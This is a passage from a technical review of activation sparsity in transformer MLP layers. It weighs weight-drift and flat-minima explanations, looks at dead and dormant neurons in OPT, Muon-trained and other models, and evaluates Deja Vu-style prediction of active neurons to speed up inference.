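Shvetsov and colleagues call the drift the precise mechanistic cause of activation sparsity, but their evidence does not establish this for transformers. In a transformer's MLP layer, the weights kᵢ determine whether a neuron fires. These weights multiply the normalized residual stream, which contains both positive and negative numbers. By Shvetsov and colleagues' own explanation of why the first layer of an MLP does not drift, kᵢ should not drift much either. They say that a transformer meets the condition for drift at the output weights vᵢ, the only ones that multiply activations,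 but vᵢ does not determine whether the neuron fires. In models with biases, drift in the bias could explain the sparsity, because the gradient on a neuron's bias equals the gradient on its pre-activation, whatever the sign of the inputs.

Two of their measurements also fit poorly with the idea that drift is the only cause. In MaxViT-Tiny with GELU or SiLU, the average weight drifted slightly upwards, but about 70% of pre-activations were negative. Adding a skip connection to a ReLU MLP cut its sparsity from about 60% to about 40%, yet transformers, which have a skip connection around every MLP layer, are the sparsest networks in the table.

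### Flat minima

The gradient theorems describe the start of training, but T5 and ViT train for many thousands of steps. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cause that could act throughout training. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if small changes hardly raise the loss and sharp if they raise it a lot. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima.

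Earlier experiments had linked both flatness and noise to sparsity. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, studied a training method that deliberately avoids sharp minima. At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

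w ← w − γ ∇L(w + ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖)

Here w is the weights, L is the loss, γ is the step size and ρ is the length of the trial move. SAM left a significant number of neurons completely inactive in a two-layer ReLU network, and Andriushchenko and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this.

For deep networks, they mainly measured how many independent directions capture 99% of the variation in a layer's features. Halfway through the layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k, SAM reduced this number from 412 to 346. They note that inactive neurons only partly explain the reduction in deep networks, so this is indirect evidence about sparsity.

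Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bricken and colleagues, who found that adding noise to the training inputs makes activations sparser. Standard training includes neither SAM nor input noise, so the 2023 paper relied instead on the noise that SGD already produces. It argued that at a flat minimum a network must tolerate small disturbances to its hidden features, and that inactive neurons are one way to do so, because a neuron whose input is well below zero does not pass a small disturbance on. The argument was a chain of inequalities with extra conditions, and for transformers it assumed that training adds noise to the weights.

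In their 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues replaced the inequalities with an exact equation. Its core takes only a few lines to derive. Take one token with input x, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on neuron i's activation. The gradient on the incoming weights kᵢ is gᵢ · σ′(pᵢ) · x, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Under ReLU the slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If N neurons are active, the squared gradients on all the incoming weights therefore add up to

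G = N × ‖x‖² × (mean of gᵢ² over the active neurons)

and dividing gives the number of active neurons:

N = G / (‖x‖² × mean of gᵢ² over the active neurons)

For example, suppose ‖x‖² = 4 and two neurons are active, with gradients of 3 and 1. Then G = 4 × (9 + 1) = 40, the mean of gᵢ² is 5, and N = 40 / (4 × 5) = 2. For a whole training set, averages replace these single values.

Peng and colleagues connect G to flatness by proving that, under cross-entropy, its average equals a quantity they call augmented flatness. This quantity has two terms. The first is a common measure of sharpness, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The second is a similar sum for the probability that the model gives to the correct label, divided by that probability. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper loss. If the labels occur exactly as often as the model predicts,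 the second term averages zero and augmented flatness equals the ordinary measure.

The argument needs one more step for transformers, because all tokens share the same weights and gradients from different tokens can cancel out. Peng and colleagues therefore consider a hypothetical network in which each token has its own copy of the weights. The flatness in the equation is the flatness of that network.

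The equation holds for any ReLU network, dense or sparse, at any point in training, apart from exceptional points where the loss is not smooth. It therefore can't explain on its own why N falls, which depends on how the other quantities change. Peng and colleagues measured those quantities in ViT-B/16 with ReLU on ImageNet-1k and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Augmented flatness rose during training, but the denominator rose faster, especially early on, so the number of active neurons fell.

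This result fits poorly with an explanation based on flat minima. By the measure in the equation, the loss became sharper while the neurons became inactive, and the sparsity came from the growth of the denominator. A preference for flat minima may have kept the sharpness from rising further, but the measurements do not test this. Peng and colleagues say they have no theory of why the quantities change as they do. They conjecture that training has already reduced the other factors in G as far as it can, so SGD can find flatter minima only by making N smaller.

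The equation does help explain why activations became denser again towards the end of training on ImageNet-1k. Peng and colleagues suspected that LayerNorm, which has trainable scale factors, was shrinking the inputs to the MLP layers and therefore the equation's denominator. They kept the factors from falling below 1, gave each token position its own trainable bias to increase the gradient noise, and replaced ReLU with a function whose slope grows with its input. With these changes, the activation ratio over the course of training fell from 10.4% to 4.6% in ViT-B/16 and from 30.2% to 15.3% in T5-Base.

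In ViT-B/16 the scale factors stayed close to the lower limit, which suggests that they would have shrunk without it, and a trial run without the limits improved sparsity much less. In T5-Base the limit on the scale factors made little difference. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the denominator matters, at least in ViT, but it provides little evidence about flatness, because Peng and colleagues tested the changes together and trained each model only once.

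### Zero output or zero slope

The derivation of the equation uses σ′(pᵢ), the slope of the activation function, rather than its output. Peng and colleagues therefore defined derivative sparsity, which counts the neurons whose slope is nonzero. Under ReLU, this equals the number of active neurons because the output and the slope are zero for the same inputs. With other activation functions, the two counts can differ. Derivative sparsity is also useful in practice because training can skip neurons with zero slope when computing gradients.

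One experiment tested whether training favours zero activations or zero slopes. It used activation functions with a flat stretch in the middle, shifted left or right and up or down by 1.6. On the flat stretch, the slope is zero but the output is 1.6 or −1.6. The pre-activations should gather where the function crosses zero if training pushes activations towards zero, and on the flat stretch if it pushes towards zero slope.

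Peng and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with four activation functions that each have a flat stretch, along with the extra biases from their other experiments. In most of the deeper MLP layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero wherever the flat stretch was, so at least 70% of the activations in those layers were not zero. They conclude that earlier explanations based on shrinking activations do not hold for activation functions in general.

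The gradient theorem probably doesn't fully explain the experiment, but the experiment doesn't prove that training favors flat minima. A neuron on the flat stretch for some input gets no gradient from that input, so it may stay there. Neurons would then collect on the flat stretch even if training had no preference for flatness. ReLU neurons get stuck below zero in the same way, which can leave them dead.

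The lack of sparsity with tanh fits the gradient argument better. Tanh is symmetric, so the average gradient pushes positive activations down and negative ones up, and nothing shifts the pre-activations in one direction.

### Do the explanations compete?

The two explanations mostly describe different stages of training. Shvetsov and colleagues found that with momentum-based optimizers such as Adam, the weights move quickly for roughly the first hundred steps and then level off, which is consistent with the early fall in T5's activation ratio. Active neurons return late in ImageNet-1k training, long after this early phase. Weight drift doesn't explain their return, but the equation at least shows which quantities to examine.

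The equation always holds, so it is also compatible with any mechanism for the early fall. If weight drift turns neurons off, the ratio of augmented flatness to the denominator must fall by the same proportion. The rapid early changes that Peng and colleagues measured could therefore be an effect of weight drift.

The two accounts differ on what pushes the neurons below zero. The gradient account attributes this to the noise that active neurons add to an untrained network's output, and the flat-minima account attributes it to the noise in SGD's steps. The proofs establish the direction of the average gradient at initialization and the equation that links sparsity to flatness. Only measurements and conjecture connect either result to the few percent of neurons that are active in a trained transformer, so the proofs do not settle the disagreement.

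Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would centre a transformer's pre-activations during the first few hundred training steps, then remove the centring. If the model still became sparse, the early drift would not be necessary. The second would use much larger batches, which make SGD's steps less noisy. Under the flat-minima account, this should leave more neurons active, while the average gradient at initialization does not depend on batch size.

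## The OPT models: neurons that never fire

In the T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined, every neuron fired at least a few times in about 400,000 tokens. Voita and colleagues found many neurons that never fired in OPT, a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models predict each token from the ones before it and use ReLU in their MLP layers. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired in over 20 million tokens.

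### Where the dead neurons are

Voita and colleagues only needed to know whether each neuron fired, so they could load one layer at a time and run their main experiments on a single GPU. Their text included Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems, computer code, court opinions and medical abstracts. Some of the text came from held-out parts of OPT's training datasets, so unfamiliar text probably doesn't explain why some neurons never fired.

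All the dead neurons are in the first half of each model's layers. Each MLP layer in the largest model has 36,864 neurons, so 70% of a layer is about 25,800. Larger models have more dead neurons, and their living neurons fire less often. Living neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead ones. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception and has no dead neurons.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found the same concentration of dead neurons early in the model when they used other text. They ran OPT-6.7B on five datasets of questions, online comments and film reviews, and looked at three layers. In the first layer, 23.35% of neurons were dead, compared with 0.24% in the middle layer and 0.14% in the last.

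### Unable to fire, or very rare?

If a neuron fires with probability p on each token, independently of the other tokens, the chance that it stays silent for n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is about 3. If a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens, we can therefore be 95% confident that its firing frequency is at most about 3 / 20,000,000, or 1.5 in 10 million.

A neuron that fires less often than that can still be useful. OPT's training data had about 180 billion tokens, so even a very rare pattern could have activated a neuron many times.

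| Firing frequency | Chance of silence over 20 million tokens | Expected firings over 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0000002% | 180,000 |
| 1.5 in 10 million | 5% | 27,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82% | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 98% | 180 |

The bound is weaker for real text because tokens are not independent. A neuron that responds to the names of chess openings might fire dozens of times in one article and nowhere else, so the number of separate passages matters more than the number of tokens. In passages of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT accepts, 20 million tokens make only about 9,800 passages. If the neuron never fires in this sample, passages that would activate it probably make up less than 3 in 10,000. If it fired on 1% of the tokens in those passages, its overall frequency could be 3 in a million, twenty times the bound for independent tokens. The sample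 gives no bound for kinds of text it doesn't include.

The weights can show whether a neuron is unable to fire on any input. In every OPT model except the 350-million-parameter one, LayerNorm rescales the input to each MLP layer so that its length is at most √d, where d is the number of entries. If LayerNorm's trainable scale and offset are folded into the neuron's incoming weights k and bias b, the neuron's pre-activation is at most √d‖k‖ + b. In the largest model d is 9,216, so a neuron can never fire if b is below −96‖k‖.

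In practice, a much smaller bias is enough to keep the neuron from firing. If inputs pointed in random directions, k · x would have a standard deviation of about ‖k‖, and with a bias of −6‖k‖ the neuron would fire on about one token in a billion. Real inputs are not random, but the gap between 6 and 96 suggests that most dead neurons could fire on some vector, even if no text ever produces it.

Voita and colleagues say that the distinction does not affect their interpretation, since neurons that respond only to extremely rare patterns would also suggest that early layers dedicate neurons to specific concepts. But it matters for anyone who wants to delete the neurons, because removing one that detects a rare pattern would remove something the model had learned.

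### What the living neurons detect

For each neuron in these layers that does fire, Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. In the largest models, that number was between one and five for a substantial share of these neurons.

Some of these neurons are token detectors, which fire on particular tokens almost regardless of context. Voita and colleagues require a detector to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and those tokens must account for at least 95% of its firings. A neuron that fired on only 60% of the occurrences of "school" would not qualify, because its response would depend on the surrounding text. When counting firings, they exclude the start-of-text marker, which causes most of the firings of many neurons.

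The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Each usually responds to variants of one word, such as "school", "schools" and "schooling". No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but each mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't, so together the layers cover more than 10,000. The model has about 2.4 million MLP neurons across its 64 layers, and only 0.2% of them are token detectors.

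Voita and colleagues also examined what the detectors write to the residual stream by comparing each detector's output vector with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. One neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens they detect, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

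They interpret this as the removal of information. The residual stream starts with the identity of the current token and has to end with a prediction of the next one, so the model may remove information that is no longer useful. But a token also rarely follows itself, so lowering the current token's score would improve the prediction anyway. OPT uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score the next token, which makes the two effects hard to separate by comparing vectors.

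Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues noticed some that never fired except at the first few positions, and then searched for more by measuring the mutual information between firing and position:

I = (1/T) Σₜ [fₜ log(fₜ / f) + (1 − fₜ) log((1 − fₜ) / (1 − f))]

Here T is 2,048, fₜ is the neuron's firing frequency at position t, and f is its frequency over all positions. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0, and one that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. They counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. A neuron that fires only on the first ten positions scores about 0.03, so they probably missed some of the neurons that had prompted the search.

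In the smaller models, many positional neurons switch on and off over alternating stretches of text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten whose active stretches are offset so that together they cover every position. The larger models have no neurons that alternate this way and seem to track exact position less closely. Positional neurons respond to the same positions whatever the text contains, so they do not fit the description of an MLP layer as a memory that matches patterns in text.

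### Do early layers run out of concepts?

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have few concepts to encode relative to their number of neurons. These layers mostly handle shallow patterns such as words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so many of them can have their own neuron in a large model. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons. This would explain why the dead neurons are in the first half of the network, why larger models have more of them, and why token detectors appear in the same layers.

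Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The detectors in the largest model cover only about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Most tokens were therefore still available to detect, although a dedicated neuron may not be useful for a rare word. In addition, the 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, even though it has more neurons than the smallest model.

Wild and Anderson tested a similar idea more directly. After training a six-layer ReLU transformer with 32,768 neurons per layer, they counted how many neurons were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. They then trained a second model with only that many neurons in each layer. If the inactive neurons in the first model had been surplus, the second model should have used nearly all of its neurons.

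| Layer | Neurons in use, first model | Share in use | Neurons in use, narrower model | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,455 | 22.7% | 1,364 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 24,807 | 75.7% | 18,529 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 22,743 | 69.4% | 16,079 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 24,478 | 74.7% | 19,455 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 27,926 | 85.2% | 24,171 | 86.5% |
| 6 | 32,200 | 98.2% | 31,730 | 98.5% |

Each layer again left a similar share unused, and the narrower model performed substantially worse. Its first layer could clearly have used more than 1,364 neurons, because the same layer in the wider model had used 7,455. Wild and Anderson conjecture that only a certain fraction of the random initial weights is a suitable starting point for the features a layer learns. In a separate comparison, however, wider models left a larger share of their neurons unused, so spare capacity may still play a part.

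### How a ReLU neuron dies

A ReLU neuron's weights get a gradient only from inputs on which it fires. On any other input, the slope of ReLU is zero, so the incoming weights and the bias get no gradient, and the activation is zero, so the output weights get none either. Weight decay shrinks weights by a small proportion at each step. If it shrinks kᵢ and the bias by the same proportion, the pre-activation keeps its sign, so weight decay doesn't make the neuron fire.

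For example, a neuron with pre-activation 0.5x + 0.2 fires on inputs of 1, 2 and 3. If one large training step lowers the bias from 0.2 to −2, the pre-activations become −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and the neuron is dead on this data. It can recover only if its inputs change. If the layers beneath it later produce an input of 5, the pre-activation is 0.5 and the neuron starts learning again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates such a recovery in a small model and suggests that inactive units are common at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

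Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a single ReLU unit mathematically and concluded that a dying unit may converge slowly whatever its initial weights. In the convolutional image models they trained, units closer to the output tended to fire less often. OPT's dead neurons are instead near the input, so ReLU alone doesn't determine where neurons die.

### Chance or training dynamics

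Wild and Anderson recorded when and where neurons stopped firing in their six-layer model. They use this record to challenge the usual explanation that neurons die by chance, when an unusual batch produces a large weight update that makes a neuron's pre-activation negative for every input.

| Layer | Active in the first batch | Switched on during training | Switched off during training | Active at the end |
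|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

All layers had the same width, learning rate and method of initialization, yet 84% of the neurons in the first layer stopped firing, compared with 4% in the last. In the last layer, more neurons started firing than stopped. Chance events that occurred at the same rate in every layer would not produce this pattern. About 5% of a layer's neurons were inactive from the start and stayed that way, so the initial weights explain a small part of the inactivity.

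Very few neurons switched off during the first 8,000 steps, after which the number rose sharply. Wild and Anderson point out that the learning rate peaked in this early period, when accidents should have been most common. However, the rate peaked at step 5,000 and then declined along a cosine curve. If the decline lasted for the whole million-step run, the rate was still 99.5% of its peak at step 50,000, by which time the counts had settled. The neurons would then have switched off at close to the highest learning rate too, which weakens the argument.

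The delay is still hard to explain by chance. If neurons in the first layer had died at a constant rate over the first 50,000 steps, about a sixth of the deaths would have occurred by step 8,000. Something about the model must have changed before most of the neurons died.

Across separate runs, higher learning rates generally left fewer neurons in use. With a peak rate of 0.001, 77.2% of all neurons were in use at the end, compared with 72.2% at 0.002 and about 70% at 0.003 and 0.005. In the first layer, the share fell from 37.4% at 0.001 to 13.3% at 0.003. Large steps may therefore kill neurons, and how vulnerable the neurons are may depend on the layer and the stage of training.

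### Why OPT has dead neurons and T5 does not

Sample size can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues used about a fiftieth as many tokens as Voita and colleagues, which should have made dead neurons look more common in T5.

Voita and colleagues point to the position of LayerNorm as a likely reason why OPT-350M has no dead neurons. That model applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP layer, while the other OPT models apply it before. But T5 also normalizes before each layer, so the position of normalization can't be what protects T5 from dead neurons.

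Biases are a more promising explanation. T5's MLP layers have none, so a neuron fires whenever k · x is positive. It can be dead only if every input lies on the same side of a plane through the origin, and varied text makes that unlikely. OPT's neurons do have biases, and a sufficiently negative bias can keep a neuron from firing even when its inputs lie evenly on both sides of the plane. T5 also differs from OPT in other ways, including its encoder and its training task, so training two otherwise identical models, one with biases and one without, would test this explanation more directly.

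### Dormancy scores and resetting

A count of dead neurons ignores those that are nearly silent. The dormancy score of Sokar and colleagues, which compares a neuron's average activity with that of its layer, covers these too. In symbols, neuron i in a layer with H neurons has the score

sᵢ = mean of |hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σⱼ mean of |hⱼ(x)|]

where hᵢ(x) is its activation on input x and the means run over the inputs.

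Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily as networks learned to play Atari games. Once dormant, neurons tended to stay that way, and removing them during training did not reduce the scores. But a network with many dormant neurons was worse at learning something new. When Sokar and colleagues trained such a network to imitate a better player, its performance declined, while a freshly initialized network kept improving.

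They traced most of the effect to targets that change during training. In reinforcement learning, a network learns partly from its own predictions, which change as it trains. On CIFAR-10 images, the number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. In games, the number kept rising even when the network learned from a fixed set of recorded play, but it fell when the targets were fixed too. Replacing ReLU reduced dormancy only slightly.

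Their remedy, ReDo, checks the scores at regular intervals and resets every dormant neuron. It draws new incoming weights from the distribution used at initialization and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the reset neuron can fire without initially changing the output. Since its activation is no longer always zero, its outgoing weights receive a gradient. Once they move away from zero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too.

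ReDo improved performance across 17 Atari games and prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred when the network made many updates for each piece of experience. Resetting random neurons or the most active ones instead made learning collapse.

Moving targets probably didn't cause OPT's dead neurons, because the next token in a training text never changes. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is closer to the Atari setting. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tracks the dormancy score in a language model during this kind of fine-tuning, which trains the model to rewrite prompts for an image generator.

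### Dormant neurons in recent models

According to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), developers moved from ReLU to GELU and SiLU partly to avoid dead neurons. These functions have a nonzero slope at almost every negative input, so a neuron that produces almost no output can still receive a small gradient. Singh and Sajjad counted such a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

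| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They suggest that SiLU is responsible for the low counts, but the threshold exaggerates the difference. GELU's output stays within the threshold for any pre-activation below about −1.5, while SiLU's stays within it only below about −3.5. (Both also stay within it near zero.) A neuron whose pre-activations are always around −2 would count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama. Biases could also matter, since OPT and Phi-2 have them in their MLP layers and the other models do not.

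Dewulf, Pai and colleagues found in *Aurora* (2026) that gated models can have many dormant neurons. They studied models trained with Muon, an optimizer that several developers have adopted for large language models. They looked for neurons with both weak activity (below 5% of the layer's median) and weak gradients (below 1% of the average for a measure of update size). Most such neurons are dormant rather than strictly dead, because their activations need not be zero.

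Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with a GELU gate, had about 5,630 dormant neurons out of 524,288. Most were in the early layers, and beyond the tenth layer they made up less than 0.1% of each layer. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model whose first MLP layer is dense, about 28.6% of that layer's 8,192 neurons were dormant.

Dewulf and colleagues repeated the test on web text, code and mathematics. In each model, more than 99% of the dormant neurons stayed dormant on every dataset, so they are unlikely to be neurons that respond to only one of these subjects. The researchers call these results preliminary because they could examine only the finished models, not their training.

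Their explanation concerns how Muon computes its updates. The incoming weight vectors of a layer's m neurons form the rows of a matrix with n columns, where m is larger than n. Muon keeps a running average M of the gradients on this matrix and factors it as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, which measure the strength of M in different directions. It then discards Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update. The squared length of row i in UVᵀ is neuron i's leverage, which determines how much its weights change. The leverages sum to n, so their average is n/m.

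If row i of M has length ε and the smallest singular value is s, the neuron's leverage is at most ε²/s². With four times as many neurons as inputs, the average leverage is 0.25. A neuron with ε = 0.05 in a layer with s = 1 has a leverage of at most 0.0025, or 1% of the average. The neuron hardly changes, so it keeps contributing little and receiving small gradients. This problem does not arise when a layer has no more neurons than inputs, because every row of the update has the same length. As expected, Dewulf and colleagues found no dormant neurons in Laguna's small experts.

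Some training methods silence neurons as a side effect of making activity sparser. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the recommended penalty on activations left more than 30% of neurons inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens.

### Removing and reviving them

Deleting a dead ReLU neuron can change a model's output only on text that would have made the neuron fire. Deleting the 25,800 dead neurons in one layer of the largest OPT model would cut about 476 million parameters, or 0.7% of the model. Removing a dormant neuron from a gated model is less safe, because the neuron's small activations may still affect the output.

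Further training alone is unlikely to revive a dead ReLU neuron, but resetting its weights, as ReDo does, could let it learn again. In language models, the best evidence comes from work on preventing dormancy during training. Dewulf and colleagues tested two changes to the Muon optimizer that give all neurons updates of similar size. U-NorMuon rescales the rows of the update matrix after the usual computation, and Aurora alternates between rescaling the rows and recomputing the update. Both prevented neuron death in the experiments.

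| Average score on eight benchmarks | Muon | U-NorMuon | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 45.6 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.2 |

Keeping the neurons active did not reliably improve these scores. At 1.1 billion parameters, U-NorMuon did slightly worse than ordinary Muon, and almost all of Aurora's gain came from one test of general knowledge, where it scored 38.8 to Muon's 29.7. Aurora's advantage in training loss did grow with the width of the MLP layers, as one would expect if Muon wastes more neurons in wide layers.

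## Deja Vu on OPT-175B: predicting which neurons to compute

Most neurons that are inactive on one token are needed for others, so a developer cannot delete them. A system could still skip them for that one token if it could predict which ones they were before computing them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Deja Vu*. They tested it mainly on OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, compared with 66 billion in the largest OPT model that Voita and colleagues examined.

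### Why loading takes longer than arithmetic

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A weight usually takes two bytes, so the processor performs about one operation per byte. According to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*, an A100, a common data-centre GPU, would have to perform a hundred times as many operations per byte before arithmetic started to limit its speed.

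Liu and colleagues calculated the times for one block of OPT-175B, spread over eight A100s.

| Layer | Data loaded per token | Loading time | Arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.12 GB | 0.07 ms | 0.0005 ms |
| MLP | 2.25 GB | 0.14 ms | 0.001 ms |

Loading the weights takes roughly 150 times as long as the arithmetic, so skipping a neuron saves time almost entirely because the GPU does not have to load that neuron's weights.

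When reading a prompt, the model has all the tokens at once, so it can use each loaded weight for every one of them. By the same calculation, a 128-token prompt requires loading 330 GB, which takes about 21 ms, and 18 ms of arithmetic. Generating 128 tokens requires the same arithmetic but loading 41,000 GB, which takes 2,600 ms.

### The two-pass test

Contextual sparsity means that a small set of neurons, different for each input, gives nearly the same output as the full model. Liu and colleagues extended the idea to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. To test for it, they ran each input through the model twice, first computing everything and recording which neurons and heads produced large outputs, then using only those neurons and heads.

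The model performed about equally well in both passes, even when the second skipped up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads. They put the overall sparsity at about 85%, which would let the model load only a seventh of these weights for each token. (MLP layers have twice as many parameters as attention layers, so a weighted average of the two upper figures would be 90%.)

The result for neurons is expected, since ReLU outputs exact zeros. Liu and colleagues found sparsity more surprising in attention heads, which have no such cutoff. They also tried choosing neurons and heads from each token's original vector, before any layer had added information from the surrounding text. Accuracy then fell at only 50% sparsity, so the right set depends on the context as well as the token.

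### Choosing neurons before computing them

The two-pass test saves no time, because its first pass computes the whole model. A system that computes every kᵢ · x to find the active neurons can skip only the vectors vᵢ, so it still loads at least half of the layer. To save more, it has to predict which neurons will be active before computing these products.

One could treat predicting the active neurons as a search for the vectors kᵢ that have the largest dot products with x. Liu and colleagues considered two standard search programs, but one took more than 4 ms and the other more than 10 ms, while computing the full MLP layer takes about 0.2 ms in practice. They instead trained a small two-layer network for each MLP layer to score its neurons, and the system loads only those with high scores. For training data, they ran the full model on 500 random samples of web text and recorded which neurons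 were active.

Such a predictor takes little compute because its hidden layer is narrow. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, used 1,024 hidden units in a similar design. For OPT-66B, the predictor has 1,024 × (9,216 + 36,864), or about 47 million weights, compared with 679 million in the MLP layer.

Liu and colleagues report that their predictors were right more than 99% of the time in the early layers and about 93% of the time in the last ones. These figures are hard to judge because, if 5% of neurons are active, a predictor that marks every neuron as inactive is right 95% of the time but misses every active neuron.

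Even a fast predictor delays the MLP layer if it runs immediately before that layer. Deja Vu therefore predicts the active neurons earlier, from the vector that enters the preceding attention layer, while that layer is still computing. Similarly, it chooses the next block's attention heads while the MLP layer is computing.

This is possible because the residual stream changes slowly. From the second layer of OPT-175B onwards, the cosine similarity between the vectors at consecutive layers is about 0.99. An update orthogonal to x and a seventh as long would give this value, since 1/√(1 + 1/49) ≈ 0.99. If the update's direction is unrelated to kᵢ, it changes the pre-activation by about a seventh of its typical size. The neurons that switch on or off are then mostly those with pre-activations near zero, which contribute little.

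### Twice as fast, one sequence at a time

At about 75% sparsity, Deja Vu generated tokens 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised software, and 4.8 to 6 times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face software. (The abstract rounds the first figure up to "over 2×".) The tests ran one sequence at a time on eight A100s. Average accuracy did not fall until sparsity passed 75%. The two-pass test, in which the right set was already known, had reached 85%, so imperfect prediction lowered the achievable sparsity by about ten percentage points.

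Skipping three-quarters of the weights did not make the model four times as fast, partly because some of the work doesn't use those weights. Liu and colleagues report that each token takes 40 ms, with 19 ms for MLP layers, 13 ms for attention, 6 ms for communication between GPUs and 2 ms for the rest. Cutting MLP and attention time by 75% leaves 8 ms for those two and 8 ms for everything else, a speedup of at most 2.5 times. The GPU also reads scattered weights less efficiently. To limit this loss, the researchers stored each neuron's weights next to one another and combined selection and multiplication in a single GPU operation.

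### Missed neurons and false alarms

If the predictor misses an active neuron, the layer's output lacks the term σ(kᵢ · x)vᵢ and no later step restores it, which reduces accuracy. Selecting an inactive neuron only wastes the time spent loading and computing it, because ReLU returns zero and the output stays the same.

The threshold for the predictor's scores sets a tradeoff between missing active neurons and computing inactive ones. In a hypothetical layer with 1,000 neurons, 50 of them active, lowering the threshold can select more of the 50 active neurons but also more of the 950 inactive ones.

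| Neurons loaded | Active neurons found | Missed | False alarms | Share of layer loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 6% |
| 100 | 48 | 2 | 52 | 10% |
| 250 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 25% |

Finding every active neuron here means loading five times as many as the layer needs.

Many of the neurons a predictor misses have little effect on the output. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) compared layer outputs with and without a predictor in a small OPT model and found that they differed by about 0.4%. The predictor was most likely to miss neurons with weak effects. *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for false alarms, most of which had pre-activations close to zero. But a predictor that is too small can hurt the language model's performance. When Song and colleagues cut one from 480 MB to 320 MB, its accuracy fell from 92% to 84%,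 and the language model's score on a commonsense reasoning test fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

Short tests can also miss the damage. In *SVDP*, Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026) compared several predictors on a version of Llama 2 7B with ReGLU layers that are mostly inactive. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, while in HumanEval and MBPP the model writes programs.

| Predictor | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval | MBPP | Speedup |
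|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 53.58 | 17.68 | 22.59 | 1.00× |
| Deja Vu | 53.50 | 2.44 | 1.54 | 1.64× |
| Polar Sparsity | 53.50 | 6.10 | 8.11 | 1.64× |
| PowerInfer | 52.99 | 15.85 | 21.15 | 1.63× |
| SVDP | 53.67 | 17.68 | 22.07 | 1.64× |

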